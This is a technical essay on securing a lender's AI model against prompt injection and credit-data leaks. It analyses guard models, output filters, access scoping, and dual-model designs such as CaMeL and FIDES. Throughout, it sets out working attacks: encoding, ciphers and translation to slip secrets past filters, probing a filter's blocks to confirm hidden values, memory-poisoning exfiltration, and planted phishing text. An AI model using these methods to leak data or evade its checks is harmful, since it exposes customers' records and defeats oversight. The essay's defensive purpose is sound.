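It is usually safer to remove only the free text and keep the date, amount and account numbers. The program can put a neutral note in the gap so that the model's answer can mention the omission. The app can then show the original wording to the customer or underwriter without passing it through the model. That person still has to read it with care, but instructions in a payment reference can't reach the assistant this way.

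### Ryt Bank's guardrail

Ryt Bank, a licensed bank in Malaysia, lets customers make payments and ask questions by typing ordinary sentences. *Banking Done Right* describes how the bank filters these messages. Each one goes first to a guard model, which is the bank's own language model with a small add-on trained for this job. The guard reads the message along with the earlier conversation and returns a short record of whether the message is safe, which of eight categories any violation falls into, and what to tell the customer. The categories include crime, hate, privacy and attempts to manipulate the system. Only messages the guard judges safe go on to the parts of the assistant that handle payments and questions.

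When staff learn of a new way to get round the rules, they can add a phrase to the guard's prompt within hours and retrain the add-on later. This is sensible because a bank can't wait for a full round of training whenever a trick becomes popular, but a blocked phrase stops only close copies of the trick.

Some categories are very broad. The guard's prompt classes attempts to change an answer's tone or length as manipulation, so a customer who asks for a shorter reply might trigger the guard. It also forbids requests for non-public personal data, a description that fits the customer's own balance. The guard has to use context to distinguish legitimate requests.

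The filter mainly addresses direct injection, because it checks what the customer sends. Customers can also upload bills and screenshots of chats, from which the assistant extracts payment details. The bank screens images for nudity and violence, but its published design includes no separate check for instructions in the extracted text. Customers must approve every transfer, which limits what an injected instruction could do with their money but wouldn't stop it from misleading them.

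The bank's researchers tested the assistant on 2,000 conversations that a language model drafted and experts corrected. Compliance experts rated five models on what the paper calls "Risk Tolerance", which combines how well the guard worked with how well the assistant avoided making things up. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The tests included jailbreaks and attempts to reveal the prompt, but the paper doesn't report an attack success rate. It claims that the guard produces fewer false alarms than keyword rules but gives no false positive rate for either. With about 50,000 users, even a low rate of wrongly blocked messages would soon show up in the bank's logs.

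## Checking answers before the customer sees them

An *output filter* checks or rewrites the model's answer before the app displays it. It works on the answer itself, regardless of what caused it, whereas an input filter has to predict what a passage will make the model do.

The app has to hold back the whole answer until the checks finish. Many chat programs show words as the model produces them, so the customer could read another person's balance before a filter finds it. Checking only the answer misses anything the model does before it answers. If the model can send emails or make payments, the same checks have to cover the contents of those requests.

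Some output checks are fixed code, and others use a guard model. Fixed code always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and instructions in the text cannot change its rules, but it detects only what a programmer could describe exactly. A guard model can detect a paraphrase or a veiled request for a password, but because it is a language model, an attacker who has influenced the answer may be able to fool it as well as the assistant.

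### Matching known secrets

The simplest check searches the answer for text that no user should see, such as the prompt itself or a password the operator has put in it. *PSM* (2025) describes a version that blocks any answer containing five consecutive words of the protected text.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested a filter of this kind against an attacker that learned from its attempts. The study, from the company Swept AI and the University of Michigan, covered nine configurations of an assistant whose prompt held three secrets: a login token, a database ID and a code for escalating requests. The attacker, another language model, sent ten direct injections per round. After each round, it rewrote the five that scored best and added approaches it had tried least. Both the attacker and the assistant ran on Gemini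 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off.

A program scored each reply from 0 to 1. It added 0.30 for each secret that appeared word for word, 0.10 for the assistant's name, and 0.05 for each run of seven or more words from the prompt. Any score above zero counted as a leak. The researchers first ran every configuration for 25 rounds, then continued with the defended ones until the score reached 0.9 or 500 rounds had passed.

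| Configuration | Round at which the score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| No defence | By round 9 |
| Input filter (pattern rules and a guard model) | 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's message | 84 |
| Instruction hierarchy written into the prompt | 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | Not in 500 rounds |
| All the defences together | Not in 500 rounds |
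| All the defences except the output filter | Not in 500 rounds (highest score 0.10) |

The four defences that relied on the assistant's own model failed after roughly 490 to 2,770 messages, and the input filter failed sooner. Attack scores typically stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped, so a short test was misleading. With security rules at both ends of the prompt, 0.4% of attacks in the 25-round test leaked anything, and the worst attack scored 0.05. By round 277, the leak rate was 3.8% and the worst score was 0.95. A bank might well notice a customer who sent thousands of such messages, but nothing in this test stopped the attacker.

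Deep and colleagues then ran the output filter alone and the full combination three times each, and recorded no leaks. Each run had 500 rounds, with 5,000 attacks in all. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, but the six runs add up to 30,000, so 15,000 is probably the figure for each configuration. When they removed the output filter from the combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak.

They also attacked an undefended assistant on three models with the providers' normal safety settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so by round 300. Each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude may have taken longer partly because it was a weaker or less compliant attacker.

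Six of the seven authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems. The paper advises companies to limit sensitive AI systems to internal staff until they have verified the defences with tools like Swept AI's. This commercial interest is a better reason to discount that advice than to doubt the leak counts, which have a separate problem.

### What the absence of leaks measured

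Deep and colleagues attribute the output filter's success to three properties. The first is that it doesn't depend on the model, so it works the same way whatever the attacker has made the model do. This is correct. The second is that it is deterministic, so no prompt can make it let a forbidden string through. This is also correct, but an attacker can still get a secret past the filter if he can get the model to write it in a form the filter doesn't recognise.

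Their third property is that the filter only has to look for a short list of known values, whereas an attacker can phrase a request in endless ways. But the model could write each value in many ways, such as by spelling a token backwards, putting a space between its characters or translating it into a code. The filter therefore faces much the same difficulty with outputs as pattern rules face with inputs.

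The conclusion also assumes that a score of zero means no secret got out. The scorer looked for secrets and phrases copied from the prompt, and the filter blocked answers containing much the same strings. A reply that gave the login token in encoded form would pass the filter and score zero, so the researchers would count it as a successful defence. The attacker was also unlikely to find such replies, because it kept the messages that scored highest and an encoded leak scored zero.

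Deep and colleagues acknowledge most of this near the end of the paper, where they write that both the scorer and the filter miss paraphrases and indirect disclosure, and that encoded output can evade them. They suggest adding a check based on meaning. They also report that their attacker sometimes extracted information by watching how the model's refusals changed, even though the model never printed the secret. The abstract still presents output filtering as the only defence that held, but the evidence supports only the narrower claim that the filter reliably stops the model from repeating known strings word for word.

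The test with the output filter removed is weaker evidence for the filter than the headline result suggests. A single secret would have added 0.30 to the score, and the highest score was 0.10, so none of the 23 leaks contained a secret word for word. They revealed the assistant's name or fragments of its instructions. By the study's measure, the other defences together protected the secrets through 5,000 attacks, although each had failed alone.

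Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested what happens when the scorer can read more than the filter. They gave an agent a fake secret and a web page with a planted instruction to send the secret to an outside address. For attacks in plain text, their filter blocked exactly what their scorer counted as a leak, and they say openly that its perfect result was true by definition. They then had the planted instruction ask for the secret in one of several encodings, and used a scorer that could decode all of them. These are the shares of test runs on GPT-4o in which the secret got out:

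| Filter | Plain text and five encodings that the second filter could decode | Three encodings that it could not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| Exact match | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Decoding, then matching | 0% | 33.3% |

Exact matching stopped only the plain-text leaks. Before searching, the improved filter undid any reversal, removed added separators and decoded two common encodings, and it stopped every leak its designers had anticipated. All the leaks in the last column came from one simple letter-swapping cipher, which got past both filters every time.

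Translation defeats exact matching too. *PSM* notes that filters based on word overlap fail when an attacker asks the model to paraphrase or translate the protected text. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (2026) measured this with hidden instruction files like those developers sell for use in agents. The researchers asked models to translate a file into Chinese or restate it in other words. Exact copies disappeared in 11 of 12 attack settings for each method, but a judging model still rated the leakage between 0.85 and 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. One alternative to string matching, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), is PromptKeeper, which uses a statistical test to detect prompt leaks.

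A scorer can avoid this problem by asking the attacker for the secret. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest scored this way. Teams protected a six-character secret in the prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama-2, using instructions, a filter written in code and a filter run by a language model. Other teams had to extract the secret and state it correctly. The organisers accepted 44 defences, and attackers broke every one at least once, although only 4% of the 137,063 conversations succeeded. About a third of the successful conversations took more than one message, whereas Deep and colleagues tested only single messages.

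Some teams in the contest also used a filter to confirm their guesses, because the assistant responded differently when its answer contained the real secret. If a lender's filter blocks only the correct balance, a customer could learn her husband's balance in the same way, by asking the assistant to repeat possible balances until one is blocked.

### Data that one reader may see and another may not

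No customer should ever see the login token in Deep and colleagues' test, so a filter could block it everywhere. The same is true of a few items in a credit-data assistant, such as the password to the lender's database, the text of its fraud rules or the security code on the back of a card. A filter that looks for exact matches is worth having for these items, preferably one that decodes common encodings first.

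Most credit data has legitimate recipients. A credit score of 612 is a correct answer for the customer it describes but a breach if the assistant gives it to her neighbour, and a filter that checks only the answer can't distinguish the two cases. Rahman and Kim acknowledge this gap in their own test, where the secret was a random string with no legitimate use, so false alarms were almost impossible. They say a proper test would need a protected value that sometimes has to go to a legitimate recipient.

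Checking answers against a list of every other customer's figures and blocking any match wouldn't work. Suppose a lender has a million customers whose card balances are spread evenly over the whole-dollar amounts from $0 to $9,999. About 100 customers would share each balance, so the filter would block nearly every correct answer about a balance. It would also miss disclosures in words. "A score in the low six hundreds" matches no stored string, yet it could give a landlord or an estranged relative the information they want. Debenedetti and colleagues similarly describe other clients' data as even harder to filter than a short secret.

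Programs that look for *personal identifiers* have a related problem, because finding an identifier doesn't settle whether it belongs in the answer. When a customer asks who received her $300 payment, for example, the answer needs to include the payee's name. Code can recognise a full card number from its length and its last digit, which is calculated from the others, and a US social security number from its nine digits and their usual grouping. Names and addresses have no fixed pattern, so developers normally train a model to find them.

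*CAPID* (2026) presents a synthetic dataset for training models to judge whether a personal detail is relevant to the question. In its example, someone says he is a warehouse supervisor whose back hurts from lifting heavy boxes, and these details should all stay because they are relevant to his question. But a customer may not have permission to see a relevant detail, such as the husband's balance when the question is about that balance. For identifiers that no reader needs in full, a lender can avoid judging relevance by having code cut every card number to its last four digits.

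### Comparing the answer with the logged-in customer

Code can decide whether a customer may see an account if it uses what the login has already established. Suppose the customer whose limit the lender cut has one card, ending 2291. Her husband has a card ending 8032, and he hasn't given her access to it. The check has three steps:

1. The program takes her customer number from the session and looks up the accounts that she may see. The list contains only the card ending 2291.
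2. When the model has written its answer, code picks out every account number, card ending and personal name.
3. Code compares the accounts with her list, and the names with her own name and those in her own records. If anything doesn't match, the app withholds the answer.

| The model's answer | What the code finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Your card ending 2291 now has a limit of $2,500 because of two late payments and a large new loan." | 2291, which is on her list | The app shows the answer |
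| "The card ending 8032 has a balance of $1,940." | 8032, which is not on her list | The app withholds the answer |
| "Your husband owes a little under two thousand dollars." | No account and no name | The app shows the answer, and the customer learns what she should not |

The code compares card endings with the customer's own list instead of looking up who holds each card, because four digits don't identify a card. Among a million cards, about 100 share each ending.

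Checking names is less reliable than checking account numbers. If the customer sends her husband money every month, his name is in her records, and the code has to allow it. An answer that gave his name and his balance of $1,940, but no card ending, would pass. The lender can block that answer by also requiring every amount to come from a record on one of her accounts. The third answer would still pass, because it contains no figure for the code to check.

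An employee on the credit desk may be permitted to see thousands of accounts, so the check would miss almost any mix-up between them. The program should narrow the list of permitted accounts to the file that the employee has open. In either kind of session, access scoping should have kept the husband's record out of the prompt, so an alarm from this check is also a sign of a fault in the scoping.

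The app should show the same neutral message whichever check fails. A message such as "you may not see this account" would confirm that the account exists.

### Figures and fixed forms

An answer about the right account can still contain the wrong number. Code can check that each figure in the answer appears in the retrieved records, which catches a miscopied digit or an invented balance. The code has to compare the label as well as the number. If the customer's new credit limit is $2,500 and the model gives that figure as her minimum payment, a search for "2,500" will still find a match.

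To check a total, the program has to add up the payments itself, because no single record shows that a customer spent $1,240 in March. But if the model chose the wrong payments, as sometimes happened in Toles and colleagues' mortgage test, a correct sum of those payments would still pass the check.

In a safer design, the model names a field, such as the new limit on the card ending 2291, and the program fills in the value from the ledger. This prevents the model from altering the figure, though it can still choose the wrong field.

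The lender can extend this to the whole answer by restricting it to a *fixed form*. To explain a reduced limit, the model might choose one of eight reasons that the lender's compliance staff have approved, and the app would display the standard wording for that reason. An injected instruction could make the model choose the wrong reason but couldn't add a request for a password. It could also leak very little information through the choice of reasons. Credit scores from 300 to 850 have 551 possible values, and three answers with eight options each allow only 8³ = 512 combinations, so an attacker would need at least four answers to extract someone's exact score.

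This protection works only if every part of the form is restricted. Code can check that a box for further comments contains text, but not that the text is harmless. A fixed form also limits the assistant to questions that its designers expected, so it suits common questions about credit limits and due dates better than an underwriter's open-ended ones.

eBay uses some of these checks on documents for payment disputes, in which the buyer's bank may take back money that a seller has received. As Sundar and Morabia (2026), in *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense*, describe it, the system writes several drafts and gives each a score,

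*C*(*y*) = Σ *w*ⱼ *g*ⱼ(*y*) / Σ *w*ⱼ,

where *g*ⱼ is the result of check *j* on draft *y*, from 0 to 1, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that check. The checks cover personal data, offensive content, the required form and rules specific to disputes. The program stops when a draft scores high enough, and it can send low-scoring or risky cases to a person. A typical run takes five attempts, finishes within 20 seconds and reaches a score of 91%.

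Averaging the checks into one score works for style but is dangerous for privacy. If the privacy check has a tenth of the total weight, a draft that fails it completely and passes everything else scores 90%, close to eBay's typical 91%. Sundar and Morabia don't say which checks account for the other nine points. A lender should block any answer that fails the identity check, regardless of its other scores.

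Repeated attempts also give a leak more chances to get through. If an injected instruction makes the model leak a balance in every draft, and a check independently misses 10% of such drafts, the chance that at least one of five drafts passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The program would then choose that draft because it had passed. After a serious failure, such as another customer's account number in a draft, stopping is safer than trying again.

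eBay's sellers won 45.7% of disputes with the new summaries and 34.6% in the comparison group. The company didn't assign cases at random, so the difference may come from the kinds of dispute in each group. Human reviewers gave the generated evidence a projected average of 3.17 out of 5, which suggests that a document can satisfy most of the formal checks and still be mediocre.

### Links, requests for passwords and web code

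The false login message in the Bunq demonstration was harmful because of its instructions to the customer. It contained nobody else's data and no wrong figures, so it would have passed all the checks described so far.

Code can limit where an answer sends the customer. It extracts every web address and removes those whose host, the part that identifies the server, isn't on a short list of the lender's own. Rahman and Kim recommend this kind of list for any system whose legitimate destinations are known in advance. The check doesn't examine the data being sent, so encoding that data doesn't help the attacker. It has to compare the whole host name rather than look for the lender's name somewhere in the address. GPT-4o sent the secret to addresses that resembled the trusted one in 40% of runs with one planted page and 70% with another, but an exact comparison in code rejects such addresses.

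The same list should apply to images, and telephone numbers need their own list. The assistant can then no longer pass on a merchant's website or telephone number, even when the customer asks for it.

Requests for passwords and security codes are harder to define. A rule that blocked every answer containing the word "password" would also block advice never to share one, and it would miss a message asking the customer to "confirm your details". The lender might combine a strict rule for the obvious phrases with a guard model for the rest. It can also have the app display a permanent notice beside the chat that the assistant never asks for login details.

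Finally, the browser has to treat the reply as text. Web pages mix text with code, and certain characters, such as the angle bracket "<", mark where code begins. *Encoding* replaces each of these characters with a harmless sequence that the browser displays as the original character. If the model writes something that looks like code, the browser displays it instead of running it. Unlike a language model, a browser enforces a boundary between commands and text, provided the app encodes every reply. In July 2026, Positive Security told a bank that its assistant's replies could run as code, and the bank fixed the flaw within two days by encoding them. A lender can also add a content security policy, a list of the servers from which the browser may load code and images, in case someone later forgets to encode a reply.

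### Guard models that read the answer

A lender that allows free text needs some way to judge meaning, because a vague description of the husband's debts, a veiled request for login details or an unauthorised promise to waive a fee can be worded in many ways. A guard model can do this, but it adds another model call before the customer gets her answer.

*Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* tested a defence that blocked any reply scoring too high on either a guard model or a measure of word overlap. Against plain requests for the hidden file, this reduced the judged leakage from 0.91 to 0.05, with no false alarms on harmless replies. It did much worse when the attacker asked for a translation or a rewording, which the paper attributes to thresholds that were too lenient for heavily altered text. Stricter thresholds would presumably also block more legitimate answers.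 In the 2024 contest, one of the three winning defence teams used a language model as a filter but did not rely on it, because an attacker who adapted could get past it.

Guard models are also inconsistent when nobody is attacking them. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how guards behave when they see retrieved documents along with the text they have to judge. The guards were three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Eight language models answered 6,795 harmful questions, with five Wikipedia passages in each prompt. Each guard then judged every answer twice, once with only the question and once with the passages added. The answer was the same both times and the passages were harmless, so the verdict should not have changed.

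Adding documents changed the guards' verdicts on answers in 8.4% of cases on average, ranging from 5% to 15% depending on the guard. The researchers examined 150 of the changed verdicts by hand and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong. If that sample is typical, the added documents made about one verdict in 20 wrong that had been right. When the guards judged the questions instead of the answers, verdicts changed in 10.9% of cases, and 72% of the changes were for the worse.

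A single document caused most of the changes in the guards' verdicts, and adding more had little further effect, so retrieving fewer passages won't solve the problem. She et al. suspect that guards associate ordinary informative text with safety. The results for questions fit this explanation, because the added documents made guards more likely to accept both harmless and harmful questions. Telling the guards to ignore the documents made their verdicts on answers somewhat steadier. Having gpt-oss-120b reason for longer lowered its rate of changed verdicts on answers by only about 1.5 percentage points.

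The guards were tested on detecting dangerous or offensive content, not one customer's balance in another's answer, and Wikipedia text is very different from a bank statement. A lender therefore can't apply the percentages to its own assistant. It can run the same experiment on its own guard with little work, because counting changed verdicts doesn't require labelled answers. It should test the guard in the role it will have, since the smaller OpenAI model was the second steadiest of the five at judging questions but the least steady at judging answers.

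How much of the customer's file a guard needs depends on what it is checking. It can recognise a request for a password from the answer alone, so the program should leave out the retrieved records for that check. This also stops an instruction in a stranger's payment reference from reaching the guard directly. To judge whether a sentence about the customer's late payments is true, the guard has to read the records, but the program can limit it to fields from the lender's own ledger, where no outsider can choose the words.

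## Limiting which records and text the model can reach

A model can't disclose a record it never received, however an attacker words the request. If a customer tries to get her husband's balance and every filter misses the attempt, the model can't reveal the balance as long as it isn't in the prompt and the program refuses to fetch it. The model might still invent a figure, which would be a wrong answer but not a breach.

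*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, advises engineers to treat the model as untrusted and to enforce limits in the code around it, as an operating system does with the programs it runs. Three of its principles apply directly to credit data. Under *least privilege*, each component gets only the permissions its task requires. Under *complete mediation*, code checks every request, with no way to bypass the check. *Secure information flow* sets rules for where data may go after a component has read it.

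### Access scoping, step by step

An assistant can be limited to one customer's records if the program, rather than the model, supplies the customer number for each request. Suppose customer 4417 logs in and asks about her account after the lender cuts her card limit. The model can request payments since March, but its request has no field for a customer number, so the program adds 4417 from her login session. The number stays the same even if she types that she is really customer 5120, or if a stranger's payment reference contains an instruction to look up 5120. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends capping an assistant's permissions at those of its user and reducing them further where possible.

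The database then applies *row-level rules*, which add a condition to every query. Here, the condition is that the row belongs to customer 4417. These rules matter most when the model writes its own queries. If hostile text makes it write a query for every balance in the table, the database returns only that customer's.

Engineers can undermine the rules by accident. Many applications connect to the database through one shared account, so they have to specify which customer each request is for. A query written by the model must not be able to change that setting. Some databases also exempt a table's owner from its rules, so the assistant should never connect as the owner.

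The program needs to apply the same restriction to the search index before it ranks anything. Suppose the lender keeps a million letters in one index and twelve belong to the customer asking. If the program ranks all the letters and then removes those she may not see, the ten closest matches may all belong to other people, which leaves her with no results. If it filters first, it ranks only her twelve, and nobody else's letter reaches the prompt. Each passage therefore needs a stored list of permitted readers, which the lender has to update as soon as permissions change, for example when a power of attorney ends.

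Caches, which save answers so that the program can reuse them, are easy to overlook. If the program looks up saved answers only by the wording of the question, the second customer to ask "What is my balance?" will see the first customer's balance. The program has to store answers under the customer number as well, and keep each customer's conversation memory separate.

An attack can also persist in an assistant's long-term memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a hostile document or website planted an instruction in the app's long-term memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text. A lender can avoid this by keeping retrieved text, and summaries of it, out of long-term memory.

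Code that limits access can have gaps too. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a check on where an agent's tool calls could send data. The check looked for fields with names such as "recipient" and "to", but the fields in AgentDojo's email tool are named "recipients", "cc" and "bcc". A programmer can completely close a gap like this once someone finds it, but can't completely remove a model's tendency to follow instructions.

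### One file or thousands

A customer who attacks an assistant scoped to her own permissions can extract only records she is already allowed to see. Scoping protects far less when the user is an employee with access to 40,000 files, because if a customer's dispute statement contains instructions to fetch some of them, every access check will pass.

The lender can limit the model's access in each session to the file the employee has open. If the program also clears the conversation when the employee moves to another file, a model following an instruction in one customer's dispute statement can reach only that customer's records.

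Some questions, such as which customers missed two payments this quarter, need data from many files. A programmer can write a query that returns customer numbers and counts but no free text, so the prompt contains nothing that an outsider wrote. A sensible rule is to allow each staff session either many files or outsiders' text, but not both. Fraud investigators would be an exception because they may need to compare letters from many customers. They would need one of the designs below that prevent a planning model from reading the letters.

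### Leaving out fields that the question doesn't need

Access scoping wouldn't have stopped the attack on the Bunq customer, because she was entitled to see the two-cent transfer. *Field minimisation* can stop such attacks by withholding free text that the model doesn't need to answer the question. It also fits the legal duty to process no more personal data than necessary.

To explain why the lender cut the customer's limit, the model needs surprisingly little:

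| Record | What the model receives | What the program leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Limit change | Old and new limits, date, reason codes | Staff notes |
| Card repayments | Each due date and the date she paid | Payment references |
| Credit report | Date and amount of the new loan | Other accounts, addresses, past searches |
| Incoming transfers | Nothing | Everything, including the stranger's one-dollar payment |

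A programmer lists in advance which records and text the model can reach for each common type of question. The model chooses the type from the customer's words before it reads any records, so text that a stranger has put in them can't influence the choice. If the model chooses wrongly, the customer gets an unhelpful answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the same approach for a booking assistant, which can look up free slots in a calendar without reading the descriptions of events.

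Other questions depend on free text. An underwriter who asks which deposits are wages needs some information from the payment references. The program can have a separate model read each reference and return one of five categories: wages, benefits, refund, transfer from a person, or other. The program then puts only the category in the main prompt.

Restricting a field to a few fixed categories leaves an attacker very little room to insert an instruction. A choice among *k* categories carries at most log₂ *k* bits, or about 2.3 bits for five categories. A 140-character reference drawn from a set of 70 characters can carry about 860 bits, which is enough to hold one. Because of this difference, the security rules in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) can accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text where they would reject free text from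 the same source.

Hostile text can still cause the separate model to put it in the wrong category. An applicant might use an injection to make a loan from a friend look like wages, though he could do the same by asking the friend to write "salary May" as the reference. The lender can check for this by comparing the sender's account with the employer's. The separate model may also misjudge honest references, as the best model sometimes did in the mortgage test by Toles and colleagues.

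### ResumeShield: a fence compared with filters

If an underwriter asks what a customer is disputing, a category won't be enough, and some model has to read the customer's words. The simplest precaution is to put delimiters around them. ResumeShield, released in September 2026, compares delimiters with filters on job applications, where the CV, like a payslip, comes from the person being assessed.

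Barach counted an attack as successful only if it changed the screening decision or the model obeyed it. Without a defence, all 72 attacks succeeded. Redacting known phrases cut the success rate to 61.1%, and removing hidden text cut it to 33.3%. The fence alone stopped every attack, while some still succeeded against all the filters combined.

The fence scored perfectly because Barach's simulated model is designed to ignore any instructions inside the fence. Barach acknowledges that a hosted model would do this only partly, but expects separation to remain better than filtering. The simulation can't establish that, because it assumes a perfect fence and compares it with imperfect filters.

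ResumeShield's detector caught 68 of the 72 attacks and flagged none of the 32 clean CVs. The four it missed were all reworded instructions in plain view. Hiding the text made an attack detectable, but leaving it visible risked a recruiter reading it. Applicants face the same choice when they tamper with some parts of a credit file, such as a payslip, because an underwriter may open the document.

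A stranger who sends a payment can write an attack openly in the payment reference, because free text is normal there and few people check it for hidden purposes. The detector caught only half of the attacks written in plain view.

ResumeShield also leaves visible false claims out of its scope. Barach cites a study of about 200,000 real CVs, around 1% of which contained hidden injections. The study also reports that made-up qualifications can work more reliably than instructions. A lender's equivalent is a payslip that shows $6,100 instead of $4,100, which a fence would pass on unchanged.

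### Six design patterns

A fence still puts the stranger's words in front of the model that chooses what the assistant does next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a stricter principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six patterns that apply it:

| Pattern | How a credit-data assistant could use it | What an attacker can still do |
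|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks one of the lender's fixed queries, and the app displays the result without showing it to the model | A customer can influence which query the model picks |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any record | Retrieved text can alter the contents of a call, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | Separate model calls turn each document into a number or category, and code combines the results | A document can falsify its own result |
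| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another model without tools reads the text | Retrieved text can falsify what the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a complete program before anything reads the records | Retrieved text can falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The program deletes the customer's question after the model has turned it into a query | Retrieved text can still influence the answer |

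Context minimisation is the only one of these defences aimed mainly at direct injection. Suppose a customer claims to be a manager and demands that the assistant confirm a fee waiver. The model turns her message into a query about fees, and the program deletes the message. The model then writes its answer from the query and her records, so her claim can't lead it to promise the waiver. However, if the query omits a detail that the answer depends on, the answer won't address what she asked.

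Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assess the patterns by reasoning through ten applications, including a database assistant and a customer-service chatbot, but report no attack tests or utility figures. They argue that a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, but that developers can leave unneeded abilities out of an agent built for one application. A lender's assistant suits this approach well because most of the questions it receives are predictable.

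### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between a planning model, which has tools but never receives untrusted text, and a reading model, which receives that text but has no tools. Ordinary code, called the controller, carries out the plan.

When an employee asks for a summary of a dispute letter, the process is:

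1. The planning model tells the controller to fetch the letter and store it as A.
2. It tells the controller to have the reading model summarise A and store the summary as B.
3. It tells the controller to display B.

The planning model has only the names A and B. An instruction in the letter may take over the reading model, but that model can't fetch another file. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which analyses such designs mathematically, finds that an injection can't add tool calls to a fixed plan and can only make the reading model's answers wrong.

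That guarantee holds only if the user's request is trustworthy and the controller keeps the reading model's free text away from the planning model. The planning model follows the user's request, so the pattern doesn't protect against a hostile customer. Willison allows the reading model to pass the planning model a category from a fixed list, as long as code confirms that the output is exactly one of the permitted values.

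Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". He gave no measurements, but he expected it to make assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and he worried that one programming mistake could let hostile text reach the planning model.

### CaMeL

A wrong answer from the reading model can cause harm even when the plan is fixed. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send a customer's statement to the email address in the customer's latest letter. The reading model finds the address. If someone has forged the letter, an instruction in it can make the reading model return the forger's address, and the controller will send the statement there.

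Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in 2025 and designed CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the planning model turns the request into a program written in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Any value calculated from it inherits its tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy.

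In the lender's case, the address came from a letter, so its tag marks it as untrusted. The policy might require an employee's approval before a statement goes to any address other than the one in the lender's own records. The interpreter would hold the email until an employee approved it, whatever the letter contained.

CaMeL guarantees that data goes only where the policy allows if the user is honest, the tags and the policy are correct, and the interpreter has no faults. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies. CaMeL's designers also warn that people who get too many approval requests start accepting them without reading them.

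The design has a privacy benefit for lenders. The planning model needs to be highly capable but receives only the request, while the reading model can be smaller. A lender could therefore use a hosted model for planning and read customers' records with a model on its own computers.

Tags on data don't stop every leak. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a program that chooses between two actions based on the reading model's output about secret notes. Suppose the assistant sends one standard letter if a customer is under investigation for fraud and another if she isn't. The customer can tell from her letter whether she is under investigation, even though neither letter contains the note. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, warn of similar leaks through error messages, timing and the number of times a program repeats a step.

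### Information-flow labels in FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also labels data but lets the planning model adjust its plan as results arrive. One label says whether the data is trusted, and another lists who may read it. Anything derived from several sources is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. If *R*(*x*) is the set of permitted readers of *x*, then for *z* derived from *x* and *y*,

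*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

Suppose a customer and the credit desk may read the customer's balance, while the credit desk and the fraud team may read a fraud note. Only the credit desk may read both records, so the assistant can't send a summary of them to the customer or the fraud team.

FIDES replaces untrusted results with named variables before the planning model can read them. The planning model can open a variable, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments. It can instead send a separate model a yes-or-no question about the contents, such as whether a letter requests a payment plan. A policy may let the planning model open the right form based on that one-bit answer.

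Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using static attacks that named the available tools. The attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off, and never with them on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes with the checks on, but the researchers dismissed these after examining them. They also excluded attacks that altered text but did not change the agent's actions or reveal confidential data, although false messages are a serious risk for bank customers.

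The zero result depends on correct labels and on trustworthy users and tools. FIDES also restricts only direct flows of data, so a customer could still infer that a fraud note exists from which letter they receive. In its standard form, FIDES treats answers to the user as harmless and doesn't check them, although Costa and colleagues say it could. A lender should add that check. An answer derived from the husband's record would keep his label however the model worded it, so the check would stop even a vague hint such as "a little under two thousand dollars". It would also block some harmless answers, because the label applies whether or not the model used the record.

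### Wrong answers and phishing text

Even a lender that adopts all these limits has to let some text through. Suppose the customer asks what the stranger's one-dollar payment was for. The assistant fetches a record she may see, the reading model describes it, and the controller displays the description. If the payment reference has taken over the reading model, the description may be a false request to log in again, even though the plan ran correctly, no data went to the wrong person, and no tool call broke a policy. Tallam and Miller, of the company SentinelAI, list the lack of a check on the final answer among CaMeL's main gaps.

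Blocking links doesn't remove the danger of a data leak. Willison describes an attack in which the assistant asks the user to copy a block of encoded text and paste it into a website. The user then leaks her own data, and the assistant never contacts an outside server.

An injection can also make a reading model misreport the file. An underwriter might then read in the summary that a letter withdraws a dispute when the letter does the opposite. Filling in figures from the ledger and showing the original letter beside the summary reduce the harm, but neither helps if the letter itself is untrue.

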